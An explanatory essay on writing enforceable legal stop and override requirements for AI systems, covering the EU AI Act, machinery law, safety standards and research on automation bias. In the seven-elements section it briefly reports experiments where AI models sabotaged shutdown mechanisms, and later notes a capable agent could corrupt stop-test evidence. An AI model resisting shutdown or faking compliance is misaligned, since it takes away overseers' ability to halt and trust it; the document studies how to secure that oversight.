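# Writing enforceable requirements for stopping or overriding AI systems

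## What a stop requirement contains and what makes it enforceable

A stop requirement is a legal rule that people must be able to stop or override an AI system, or that they must stop it in stated circumstances. The European Union, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California have adopted such rules since 2020, usually as a sentence or two in a much longer text. They are still rare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found that only seven of forty laws, standards and company policies on AI contain a binding stop requirement. Only three of those seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

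An AI model is the trained component, a large set of numbers fitted to data that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the complete working product built around one or more models. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement because it has direct access to tools such as browsers, code and outside accounts. The distinction between model and system matters for stopping because a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which the program that holds the email account carries out. Someone can therefore block the email without doing anything to the model, and emails the model has already requested can still go out after it is stopped.

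European law also distinguishes between two parties who might stop an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer.

### Seven elements of a stop requirement

Suppose a legislature enacts the plainest wording available: "operators must be able to switch the system off." The clause leaves seven matters undecided.

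1. Who may act. In everyday English an operator is the person at the controls. In the EU AI Act the word covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Permission to act is also different from a duty to act. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, yet in February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later.

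2. On what trigger. One of Korea's laws lets an agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's AI law waits for a serious incident. A deployer in the EU must suspend its use of a high-risk system once it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. The same malfunction could require a stop on Monday under one of these wordings and not until Friday under another.

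3. What has to stop. Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at one site can leave the activity running elsewhere. If a deployer shuts down the program's server, the model goes on answering everyone else who calls it.

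4. In what end state. Off is not always safe. In a chemical plant an abrupt stop can cause the very release that the operators want to prevent. An agent halted halfway through a batch of payments leaves some creditors paid and others not, and the next person to start it may pay the first group twice.

5. How fast. Physics sets a minimum for a braking train, but the clause sets no maximum for anything. California's AI Transparency Act gives a provider ninety-six hours to revoke a licence in certain cases. A limit for an agent that trades securities would have to be far shorter.

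6. Whether the system may interfere. Nobody has to ask this about an escalator. In experiments that Perez reviews, however, AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish an assigned task. A clause about what operators can do places no limit on what the system may do in response.

7. What proves compliance. It could be a live demonstration, a log, a certificate or the provider's word. Under the EU AI Act, Perez points out, nobody has to confirm that a system has actually ceased to run.

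### Override, stop, shutdown and the market measures

The third element causes the most confusion because legal texts use half a dozen similar terms for actions that leave different amounts of the system running.

| Act | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Someone disregards, replaces or reverses an output, and the system keeps running | A bank employee approves a loan that a scoring system rejected |
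| Stop | Someone interrupts a running system so that it takes no further action | A warehouse worker halts a robot in mid-task |
| Shutdown | Someone ends the operation of a model or system for all its users | A developer takes a model offline worldwide |
| Suspension of use | One deployer ceases to use a system that others go on using | A hospital turns off a triage tool after a run of errors |
| Withdrawal | Someone keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market | A distributor removes a product from its catalogue |
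| Recall | Someone takes back or disables a system that deployers already have | A provider disables a faulty screening tool at every employer that bought it |

Withdrawal and recall have distinct legal meanings in European law, and a drafter who confuses them can write a requirement that fails to stop systems already in use. Withdrawal leaves every installed copy running, whereas recall, as the EU AI Act defines it, includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system.

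An order to suspend access for some people can become, in effect, a shutdown. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

### The duty to build a stop and the power to order one

The failure in that episode was a mismatch between a capability duty and an order power, either of which can exist without the other. A capability duty requires a party to build and maintain the means of stopping a system, whether or not anyone ever uses them. An order power lets a public authority require a party to stop, restrict or withdraw a system.

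Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a way for the human overseer to interrupt them, but no public authority may require the overseer to use it. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization does nearly the reverse. The head of any central agency may require a firm to activate an emergency shutdown, but the responsible minister can only recommend that firms build the function. An agency could therefore order a stop that nobody has the means to carry out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would both require firms to build the capability and allow the government to order its use, with fines of up to $2 million a day for lapses in the capability and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

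An intermediate form requires a private party to stop a system on its own initiative once a trigger occurs. One example is the deployer's duty under EU law to suspend use, which depends on the deployer's judgment that the trigger has occurred and often on the provider's help in carrying out the stop.

Perez found that when an AI system did harm, the legal or institutional authority to stop it was missing more often than the technology. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and Perez retained 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but some element of it was missing, which was authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

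That total makes the case for order powers look stronger than it is for physical harms and agentic systems. Authority was the missing element in only 20 percent of cases involving physical harm and 14 percent of cases involving agentic systems. The agentic figure rests on 35 incidents, and most of the technical gaps among them involved vehicles and robots, with only six involving software agents. The overall majority for authority also depends heavily on Perez's decision to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Perez concedes that another reader might class many of them as technical. The difference between types of case is still plausible. A court could have suspended a scoring tool used in sentencing if it had had a clear power to do so, but no legal power would have helped with a security robot that lacked the means to detect a hazard in time.

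### Prescribing a device, a result or a process

A legislature that has chosen a capability duty must still decide how to frame it. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* summarises a scheme by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, that separates rules about means from rules about ends. The scheme gives three main options for stop requirements.

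A device rule requires specific equipment. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at the train. Coglianese recommends this kind of rule where the risk is stable and similar across firms. AI risks fit that description poorly. A chatbot, a delivery robot and a trading agent have no common part on which a legislature could require a stopping device.

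A result rule sets a measurable outcome and lets the firm choose how to achieve it, for example "no new transaction later than two seconds after the stop command." The same rule can apply to many different system designs. But the regulator must be able to monitor the result, or a firm may meet the figure on paper while evading the rule's purpose. Volkswagen did this when it programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Perez notes that managers and engineers devised that scheme, whereas a capable AI agent could itself corrupt the evidence. Passing a stop test is therefore weaker evidence for such an agent than it would be for a car.

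A process rule governs a firm's planning and management by requiring it to analyse how a stop could fail, write a shutdown plan, rehearse it and keep records. For example, California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that such rules work best where firms differ widely and their outputs are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for AI. The drawback, they add, is ambiguity about what counts as good management. An inspector can easily confirm that a shutdown plan exists, but two competent inspectors may disagree about whether it is good.

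Coglianese's scheme has a fourth option, a general duty to avoid harm, with a penalty if harm occurs. This duty gives firms a reason to build a stop, but inspectors have nothing to check beforehand.

### How European product law supplies the detail

The EU's New Legislative Framework, which dates from 2008, is its standard method for turning broad legal wording into specifications a manufacturer can build to. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes it as a set of reference provisions that the EU applies to each sector's product law. The legislation defines mandatory essential requirements, and harmonised European standards set the technical specifications for meeting them. ECOS (2026), a non-governmental organisation working on standards, wants any reform to preserve this division. For a stop requirement, the law might require a system to halt in a safe state, and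 the standard would then specify what that state is for a given class of system, how quickly the system must reach it, and how to test that it does.

To create a standard with legal effect, the European Commission first sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose experts draft the text. The Commission then reviews the text and, if the review is favourable, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained to the EU Ombudsman. From then on, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. For the AI Act, those can be any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, according to the Commission's standardisation request.

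EN 18286, the first standard in support of the AI Act, appeared in July 2026 and specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In the terms used above, it is a process rule, because it covers how a provider runs its organisation. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission proposed in October to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Several generations of AI models can still appear and be replaced in four years.

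Conformity assessment, the third part of the method, is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Depending on the product, either the provider or an independent body carries it out. For a stop requirement, the assessment can establish that the function exists and works under test conditions, but not that a deployer will use it two years later. Where no standard yet defines the safe state, a provider that assesses its own system has to interpret the term itself before judging whether it has complied.

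### Four tests of enforceability

A stop requirement is enforceable if it meets four conditions. First, two inspectors who examine the same facts separately would reach the same verdict. Second, they can observe the fact that decides the verdict in a log, a measurement or a physical part. Third, a named party is responsible for meeting the requirement. Fourth, a breach leads to a sanction.

California's AI Transparency Act nearly passes all four tests. It requires providers of generative AI to build in a disclosure of where content came from. If a provider knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer include that disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the state's Attorney General can sue to compel it. The deadline is measurable, the revocation leaves a record, and the responsible party is clear. Only the trigger is open to dispute,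 since inspectors may disagree about what a provider knew. But an enforceable rule can still have little effect, and in this case the system keeps running wherever else the provider has licensed it.

"Operators must be able to switch the system off" is a much weaker requirement. One inspector would accept a developer that can take its model offline for everybody, another would insist that each deployer be able to halt its own copy, and a third might reject both because the halt takes an hour. Compliance is also hard to observe, because an ability is invisible until someone exercises it, and no one has a right to demand a demonstration. Under the EU's definition of "operator", an importer, a distributor and a provider could each claim that another was responsible. The clause has no sanction of its own. A general penalty provision elsewhere in the statute could supply one, but an authority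 would first have to prove a breach, and the clause does not specify what would count as one.

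## Overriding an output under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, covers override and applies to high-risk systems. Most of these either help to make sensitive decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and granting benefits (listed in Annex III), or form part of products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices (Annex I). A large amendment to the Act took effect in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no change to this article.

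### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use or foreseeable misuse, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Paragraph 3 divides the work of oversight between provider and deployer. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system where that is technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring tool could hide the score until the loan officer has entered her own assessment, or it could write in the instructions that the bank should allow ten minutes per application. An inspector can test the hidden score before the tool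 goes on sale, but whether the bank can allow ten minutes depends on how many loan officers it employs.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", with the system as the provider supplies it:

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
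- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

A last item, point (e), covers interrupting the system with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 4 requires that people be able to override an output, but it never requires them to do so. Point (b) requires the least, because a notice on the screen may be enough to make people aware of a bias, even though they can still have it.

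Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only number in Article 14, and it is easy to check by looking for two confirmations in a log. If nobody does anything, the match has no effect. But the Act does not define "separately", so a second officer might confirm a match after seeing a colleague's verdict. The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

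Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Training may be the hardest of these to get right. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, who uses judges as an example. They have plenty of judicial training, Walter says, but there is little research on what would improve their judgment of AI advice.

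### Dates, fines and guidance

Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that bought a fraud-detection tool in 2026 and kept its design unchanged could therefore use it for almost four years before Article 14 applied.

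Under Article 99, providers and deployers who breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendment extends this to firms that have just outgrown that category. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so the benefits agency might face no fine.

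The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. In May it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which deal only with the preliminary question of which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that putting a human in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

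### Override, veto, correction and appeal

The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse". An override leaves the system running, and a workable definition adds three conditions: the system has produced an output for a particular case, a person with authority over the case has chosen a different result, and that result takes effect in place of the output. If an official writes a dissenting note but the computer still stops the payment, the official has not overridden the output. An official who never opened the tool has not overridden an output either, although point (d) also protects that choice.

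Point (d) uses the words "in any particular situation", so a tool that allows overrides only in certain cases would probably fall short. For example, a recruitment tool might let staff change a ranking only where the software has misread a CV. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for a compliance review, including whether overseers can override outputs "beyond predefined exceptional cases" and how the system logs overrides. The recruitment tool would do badly on the first of these questions.

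An override can come before or after the output takes effect. Suppose a tool flags a benefit claim as fraudulent. If an official rejects the flag before the agency acts on it, that is a veto, and the claimant's payments continue. If the agency has already suspended the payments and an official restores them three weeks later, that is a correction. The correction reverses the output, but the claimant has already missed a rent payment. Point (d) covers both, so a provider could argue that a system that allows only corrections satisfies it.

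An appeal differs because the claimant has to start it. They must learn of the decision, understand it and object, and people who do not object get no review. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, similarly distinguishes reviewing an AI's suggestions before anyone implements them from reviewing its decisions once someone appeals or a problem appears. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene, and Article 14 is meant for the cases that nobody contests.

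A drafter also has to decide what happens when the overseer does nothing. If a fraud flag takes effect only when an official confirms it, a distracted official lets some fraud through, but if it takes effect unless an official rejects it, a distracted official cuts off innocent people. Paragraph 5 requires confirmation for biometric matches, and point (d) leaves the choice open for everything else.

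### One minute for each fraud flag

Suppose an official at the benefits agency reviews 400 flags a day. She can reject any of them with a click, and no supervisor will reverse her. At a minute each, the flags take six hours and forty minutes, which is about a full working day with breaks.

The arrangement satisfies point (d). Points (a) and (c) are harder to satisfy, because probably no one can interpret a flag correctly without reading the claimant's file, and a minute is too short to read it. The provider will reply that it supplied the button, the explanation and the manual, and that the agency chose the workload. The agency will reply that the official is competent, trained and authorised. The Act does not specify whether the "support" she is due under Article 26 includes time, so inspectors could reasonably disagree.

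The official may also have less authority than she appears to. *TechDispatch human oversight* (2025), part of a European data-protection series, lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as a mistaken assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric", which would protect the official if she ends the day ten flags behind because she spent eleven minutes on a doubtful one.

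Suppose an inspector's log records that she rejected 8 of the 400 flags, or 2 percent. That rate depends on three quantities: the share of flags that are wrong (*w*), the share of wrong flags that she rejects (*d*), and the share of correct flags that she rejects by mistake (*f*).

*override rate = w × d + (1 − w) × f*

Suppose the reviewer never rejects a correct flag, so *f* is zero. If 2 percent of an agency's flags are wrong and she catches every one, the override rate is 2 percent. An agency where 40 percent are wrong and the reviewer catches one in twenty has the same rate, but 152 wrong flags get through there every day. To tell the agencies apart, the inspector has to know which flags were wrong. This requires re-examining a sample of them without time pressure, or adding some false flags to the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

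The agency has a separate legal problem if its officials almost never reject a flag. In its *Schufa* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could try the same argument about a flag that officials accept 98 percent of the time.

### How well people override

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks cases like this are typical. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, and Green concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to do this. In Green's view, the policies therefore make things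 worse by legitimizing flawed tools and helping vendors and agencies escape accountability for the harm.

More recent experiments give a better idea of which errors people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States a task paced much like the official's. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, without an AI, and planted errors in them. Only the last seven tables counted, and participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each.

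Participants caught 82 percent of typing errors and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 percent of the errors that could be found only by applying the definitions supplied with the task. They also made the opposite mistake, as only 21 percent accepted a figure that was correct for a technical reason.

A false fraud flag is likely to resemble the errors that people missed. The payment records may be accurate and still not show fraud, because of a rule about shared households or backdated wages. The official has to know that rule and think of it within the minute.

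Beck and colleagues also made disagreeing take more effort for some participants, who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. Attitudes mattered more, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Before any adjustment, time spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, but slower participants did better once the researchers adjusted for attitudes, demographics and the version of the task. The researchers did not set different time limits, so the experiment does not show whether a second minute per flag would improve accuracy.

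These participants were crowdworkers with little at stake. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead tested 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of twelve pairs. Some had no AI, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

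The warning did not make them more selective. In a conference abstract on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Financial incentives may partly explain this. Participants earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic model was the more accurate one, so rejecting its advice for the sake of fairness could reduce their earnings. Real employers create the same conflict, and in follow-up interviews and workshops participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override, which Article 14 does not provide.

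People deferred far more in the résumé-screening experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. The 528 participants evaluated candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models that had racial preferences. Without AI help, the participants showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks around 90 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

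I would not expect one rate of automation bias to emerge from all this, and neither does the literature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Expertise seems to reduce it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine had also done this, and they found much weaker effects than the other six.

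### The case for keeping the duty

The findings on experts are the best evidence in favour of Article 14, since it is meant for people doing their own jobs. They also suggest that the deployer's duty to choose competent people matters more than the provider's duty to supply a button. Even a poor overseer can be better than none, because a reviewer who catches 31 percent of the subtle errors and 82 percent of the obvious ones spares some people a wrong decision. Each correct output the reviewer rejects reduces that benefit.

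The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of oversight that worked. Child welfare experts in the UK corrected erroneous advice from an algorithm, and operators of autonomous cars stepped in when the cars were getting into danger. The article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It proposes keeping human oversight and making tests of it compulsory.

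Green would go further and require a government agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Both proposals would stop the benefits agency from assuming that its official catches errors, but they differ over how much an overseer can be trusted to do after testing ends.

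Much of the disagreement is about whether having an overseer weakens the other safeguards. The Act formally prevents this, because the provider must meet the requirements on risk management, data and accuracy whether or not a human reviews the output. But Green's worry about blame remains, because when a wrong flag ruins somebody, the agency can blame the official who had a minute to reject it.

### A limit on steering force

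UN Regulation 79, an international rule on vehicle steering, provides an example of a measurable override requirement. It covers systems that help steer a car, for example by keeping it in its lane. The driver "remains in primary control", in the words of an older version on EUR-Lex, and must be able to override the system by turning the wheel with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms.

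To test a lane-keeping system, a driver takes the car round a marked curve with the system on, then turns the wheel against it until the car leaves the lane, while an instrument records the force. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a proposed amendment to the regulation that would require at least 100 readings a second in dynamic tests, specify how to filter the signal for sideways acceleration, and allow testers to measure the force with a sensor inside the car or an external device such as a steering robot. With the measurement specified in this detail, two laboratories that test the same car should get nearly the same figure.

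The figure measures how hard it is for drivers to carry out a decision they have already made. It leaves out whether they were watching the road, noticed the danger in time, or were right to intervene, so a car that passes the test may still have a driver who is asleep.

An office version of the rule could require that rejecting an output take no more effort than accepting it, counted in clicks, form fields and approvals. Beck and colleagues' typing requirement shows that even a small difference in effort changes what people do. An inspector could check compliance at the official's desk in a few minutes. The agency would fail if confirming a flag took one click and rejecting it required a written justification. If it wanted reasons for its records, it would have to ask for them in both cases, which would use up more of the minute. This check would not measure whether the official catches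 false flags. To measure that, the agency would have to put known false flags in her queue on an ordinary working day, and the law would have to set the share she must catch.

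## Emergency stops in machinery law and standards

European law is far more specific about stopping machines than about overriding outputs. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers presses, saws, conveyor lines, industrial robots and most other equipment with powered moving parts. It will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Its requirements for stopping are in Annex III, which sets out what manufacturers must achieve before they sell a machine.

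### What a machine must do when someone stops it

The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex requires every machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop. Once the dangerous movement has ended, the machine must cut the power to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move its parts. Sometimes the work requires the power to stay on, for example when a robot holds a heavy part while a worker adjusts it. The regulation allows this "operational stop" if the standstill is monitored and maintained.

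Most machines also need at least one emergency stop device to avert actual or impending danger. People must be able to identify it, see it and reach it quickly. It must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger a protective movement, such as opening a pair of rollers that has caught someone's hand.

Several provisions settle what happens when commands conflict:

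- The stop control has priority over the start controls. If one worker presses start while another presses stop, the machine stops.
- The emergency stop works in every operating mode, including modes that disable other controls.
- Where a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the rest, except for their stop controls. Only one person at a time can run the machine, but a person at any position can stop it.
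- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, even a failure of the power supply or the network connection.

The emergency stop command holds until someone deliberately disengages the device. Disengaging it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart by a further action. Without this rule, a worker who released the button could accidentally start a press with a colleague's arm still inside.

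When machines work together, the stop controls on each one must also be able to stop any of the others that would be dangerous if they kept running. For example, the emergency stop on a conveyor that feeds a shredder must be able to stop the shredder too. The manufacturer can leave a harmless extractor fan out of the circuit.

The regulation does not require an emergency stop on hand-held and hand-guided machines, such as angle grinders, or on machines where one would not reduce the risk. Separate braking rules cover the travelling function of self-propelled machines. In all other cases, the emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards and cannot replace them, so a manufacturer may not use it as a reason to leave a blade exposed.

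Annex III also requires manufacturers to design a machine so that its user can test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment the tests need. A clause such as "operators must be able to switch the system off" contains no such testing requirement. Annex III defines "operator" more narrowly than the AI Act does, as the people who install, run, clean, repair or move the machine.

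### Self-evolving control systems and remote supervisors

The regulation adds requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. For example, if a robot stacks boxes and adjusts its grip and path from experience, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. The robot may therefore learn a faster route to the pallet only if it still obeys the speed limit that applies near people.

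If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. These records are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Annex III does not define "self-evolving", and a manufacturer could argue that a vision model trained at the factory and never updated does not evolve.

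Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, may have a supervisor who watches remotely and only part of the time. The regulation allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and it must be unable to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

The supervisor may take these actions only when able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when the protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for a remote start but could work against its purpose for a remote stop. Read literally, it prevents the supervisor from stopping a moving tractor when the camera fails, even though losing sight of the tractor is a good reason to stop it. The problem is limited because the tractor's own control system must perform the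 safety functions without the supervisor.

The rule for remote-controlled machines is better drafted. They must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if a stop signal arrives, if a safety-related part has a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition means that a broken radio link stops the machine even if nobody notices the failure.

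### How the July 2026 amendment changed the link with the AI Act

Until July, an AI system that performed a safety function in a machine, such as a camera that detects people, was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's amending regulation moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Article 14 is not one of them, so the duty to build in human oversight no longer applies directly to AI in machinery.

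The European Commission must use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards on AI, manufacturers who follow those written for the AI Act can benefit from a presumption of conformity.

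Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026) that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake never engages. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would explain the failure. They argue that standards cannot fill the gap because a standard cannot create a protection that the legislation does not guarantee.

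Their complaint is weaker on timing than on content. The same amendment postponed Article 14 to 2 August 2028 for products of this kind, so machinery is no further behind than, say, medical devices, though all of them are a year behind the original Act's schedule. The Machinery Regulation's own stop provisions will apply from January 2027, about eighteen months before the delegated acts must apply. But the records it requires would not help the forklift driver, because they are kept to answer an authority's request, and they may not be kept at all if the braking system does not count as self-evolving. It is unclear whether the delegated acts will do better, and EUROGIP also expects their effectiveness to depend on their precise content.

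### The standards behind the red button

"As quickly as possible" is not something an inspector can measure. Technical standards turn the phrase into design choices and numbers.

ISO 13850 specifies the emergency stop function. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, and it must override all other functions, in the wording Perez quotes. An emergency stop on a touchscreen that asks for confirmation would therefore not comply.

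IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the actuators goes off at once | A small conveyor loses power and halts | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | A robot arm slows its joints, then loses power | Yes |
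| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | A robot arm halts and holds its position | No |

The manufacturer chooses between categories 0 and 1 through a risk assessment. Cutting the power at once can be less safe than braking first, because a heavy spindle without power may coast for a minute, while its motor could stop it in seconds. Category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency because it leaves the machine powered, and a fault in the control system could set it moving again.

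A stop function also has to work when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e, according to the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to operate. Level c allows between one and three such failures per million hours, and level e allows fewer than one per ten million hours. In continuous operation, three failures per million hours would be about one every 38 years.

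The designer determines the level a machine needs by considering how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop. The designer then calculates whether the circuit reaches the required level, using the failure rates of its components, their arrangement, and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. This method works for relays, valves and brakes, but less well for the forklift's camera, because a vision model can fail to recognise a person even when every component works correctly.

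The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 divide responsibility for industrial robots between the manufacturer and the integrator. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, in which the integrator has added a gripper, a workpiece, fences and sensors. Stopping depends on both the robot and the application, since an arm carrying a heavy load at full reach takes longer to stop than an empty one. The manufacturer supplies data on stopping times and distances, which the integrator uses to decide where to put the fences and sensors. The new editions also state reliability requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly, incorporate rules on robots that share a workspace with people, and address cybersecurity where it affects safety.

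### Protective stops and a distance an inspector can measure

A person triggers an emergency stop deliberately, while a protective stop halts the machine automatically when a worker opens a gate or breaks a light beam. Under Annex III, opening an interlocked guard must trigger a stop command. If a worker could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the guard must stay locked until the danger has ended. If a component of such a device fails, the failure must stop the machine or prevent it from starting.

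A light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, cannot physically hold anyone back. It has to be far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before a hand arrives. ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 2024, gives the minimum distance:

*S = (K × T) + D + Z*

*S* is the separation distance in millimetres, and *K* is the speed at which a person approaches. *T* is the time from when the curtain detects someone until the dangerous movement ends. *D* is how far a person can reach through the curtain before it reacts, and *Z* is any extra allowance, such as for measurement error.

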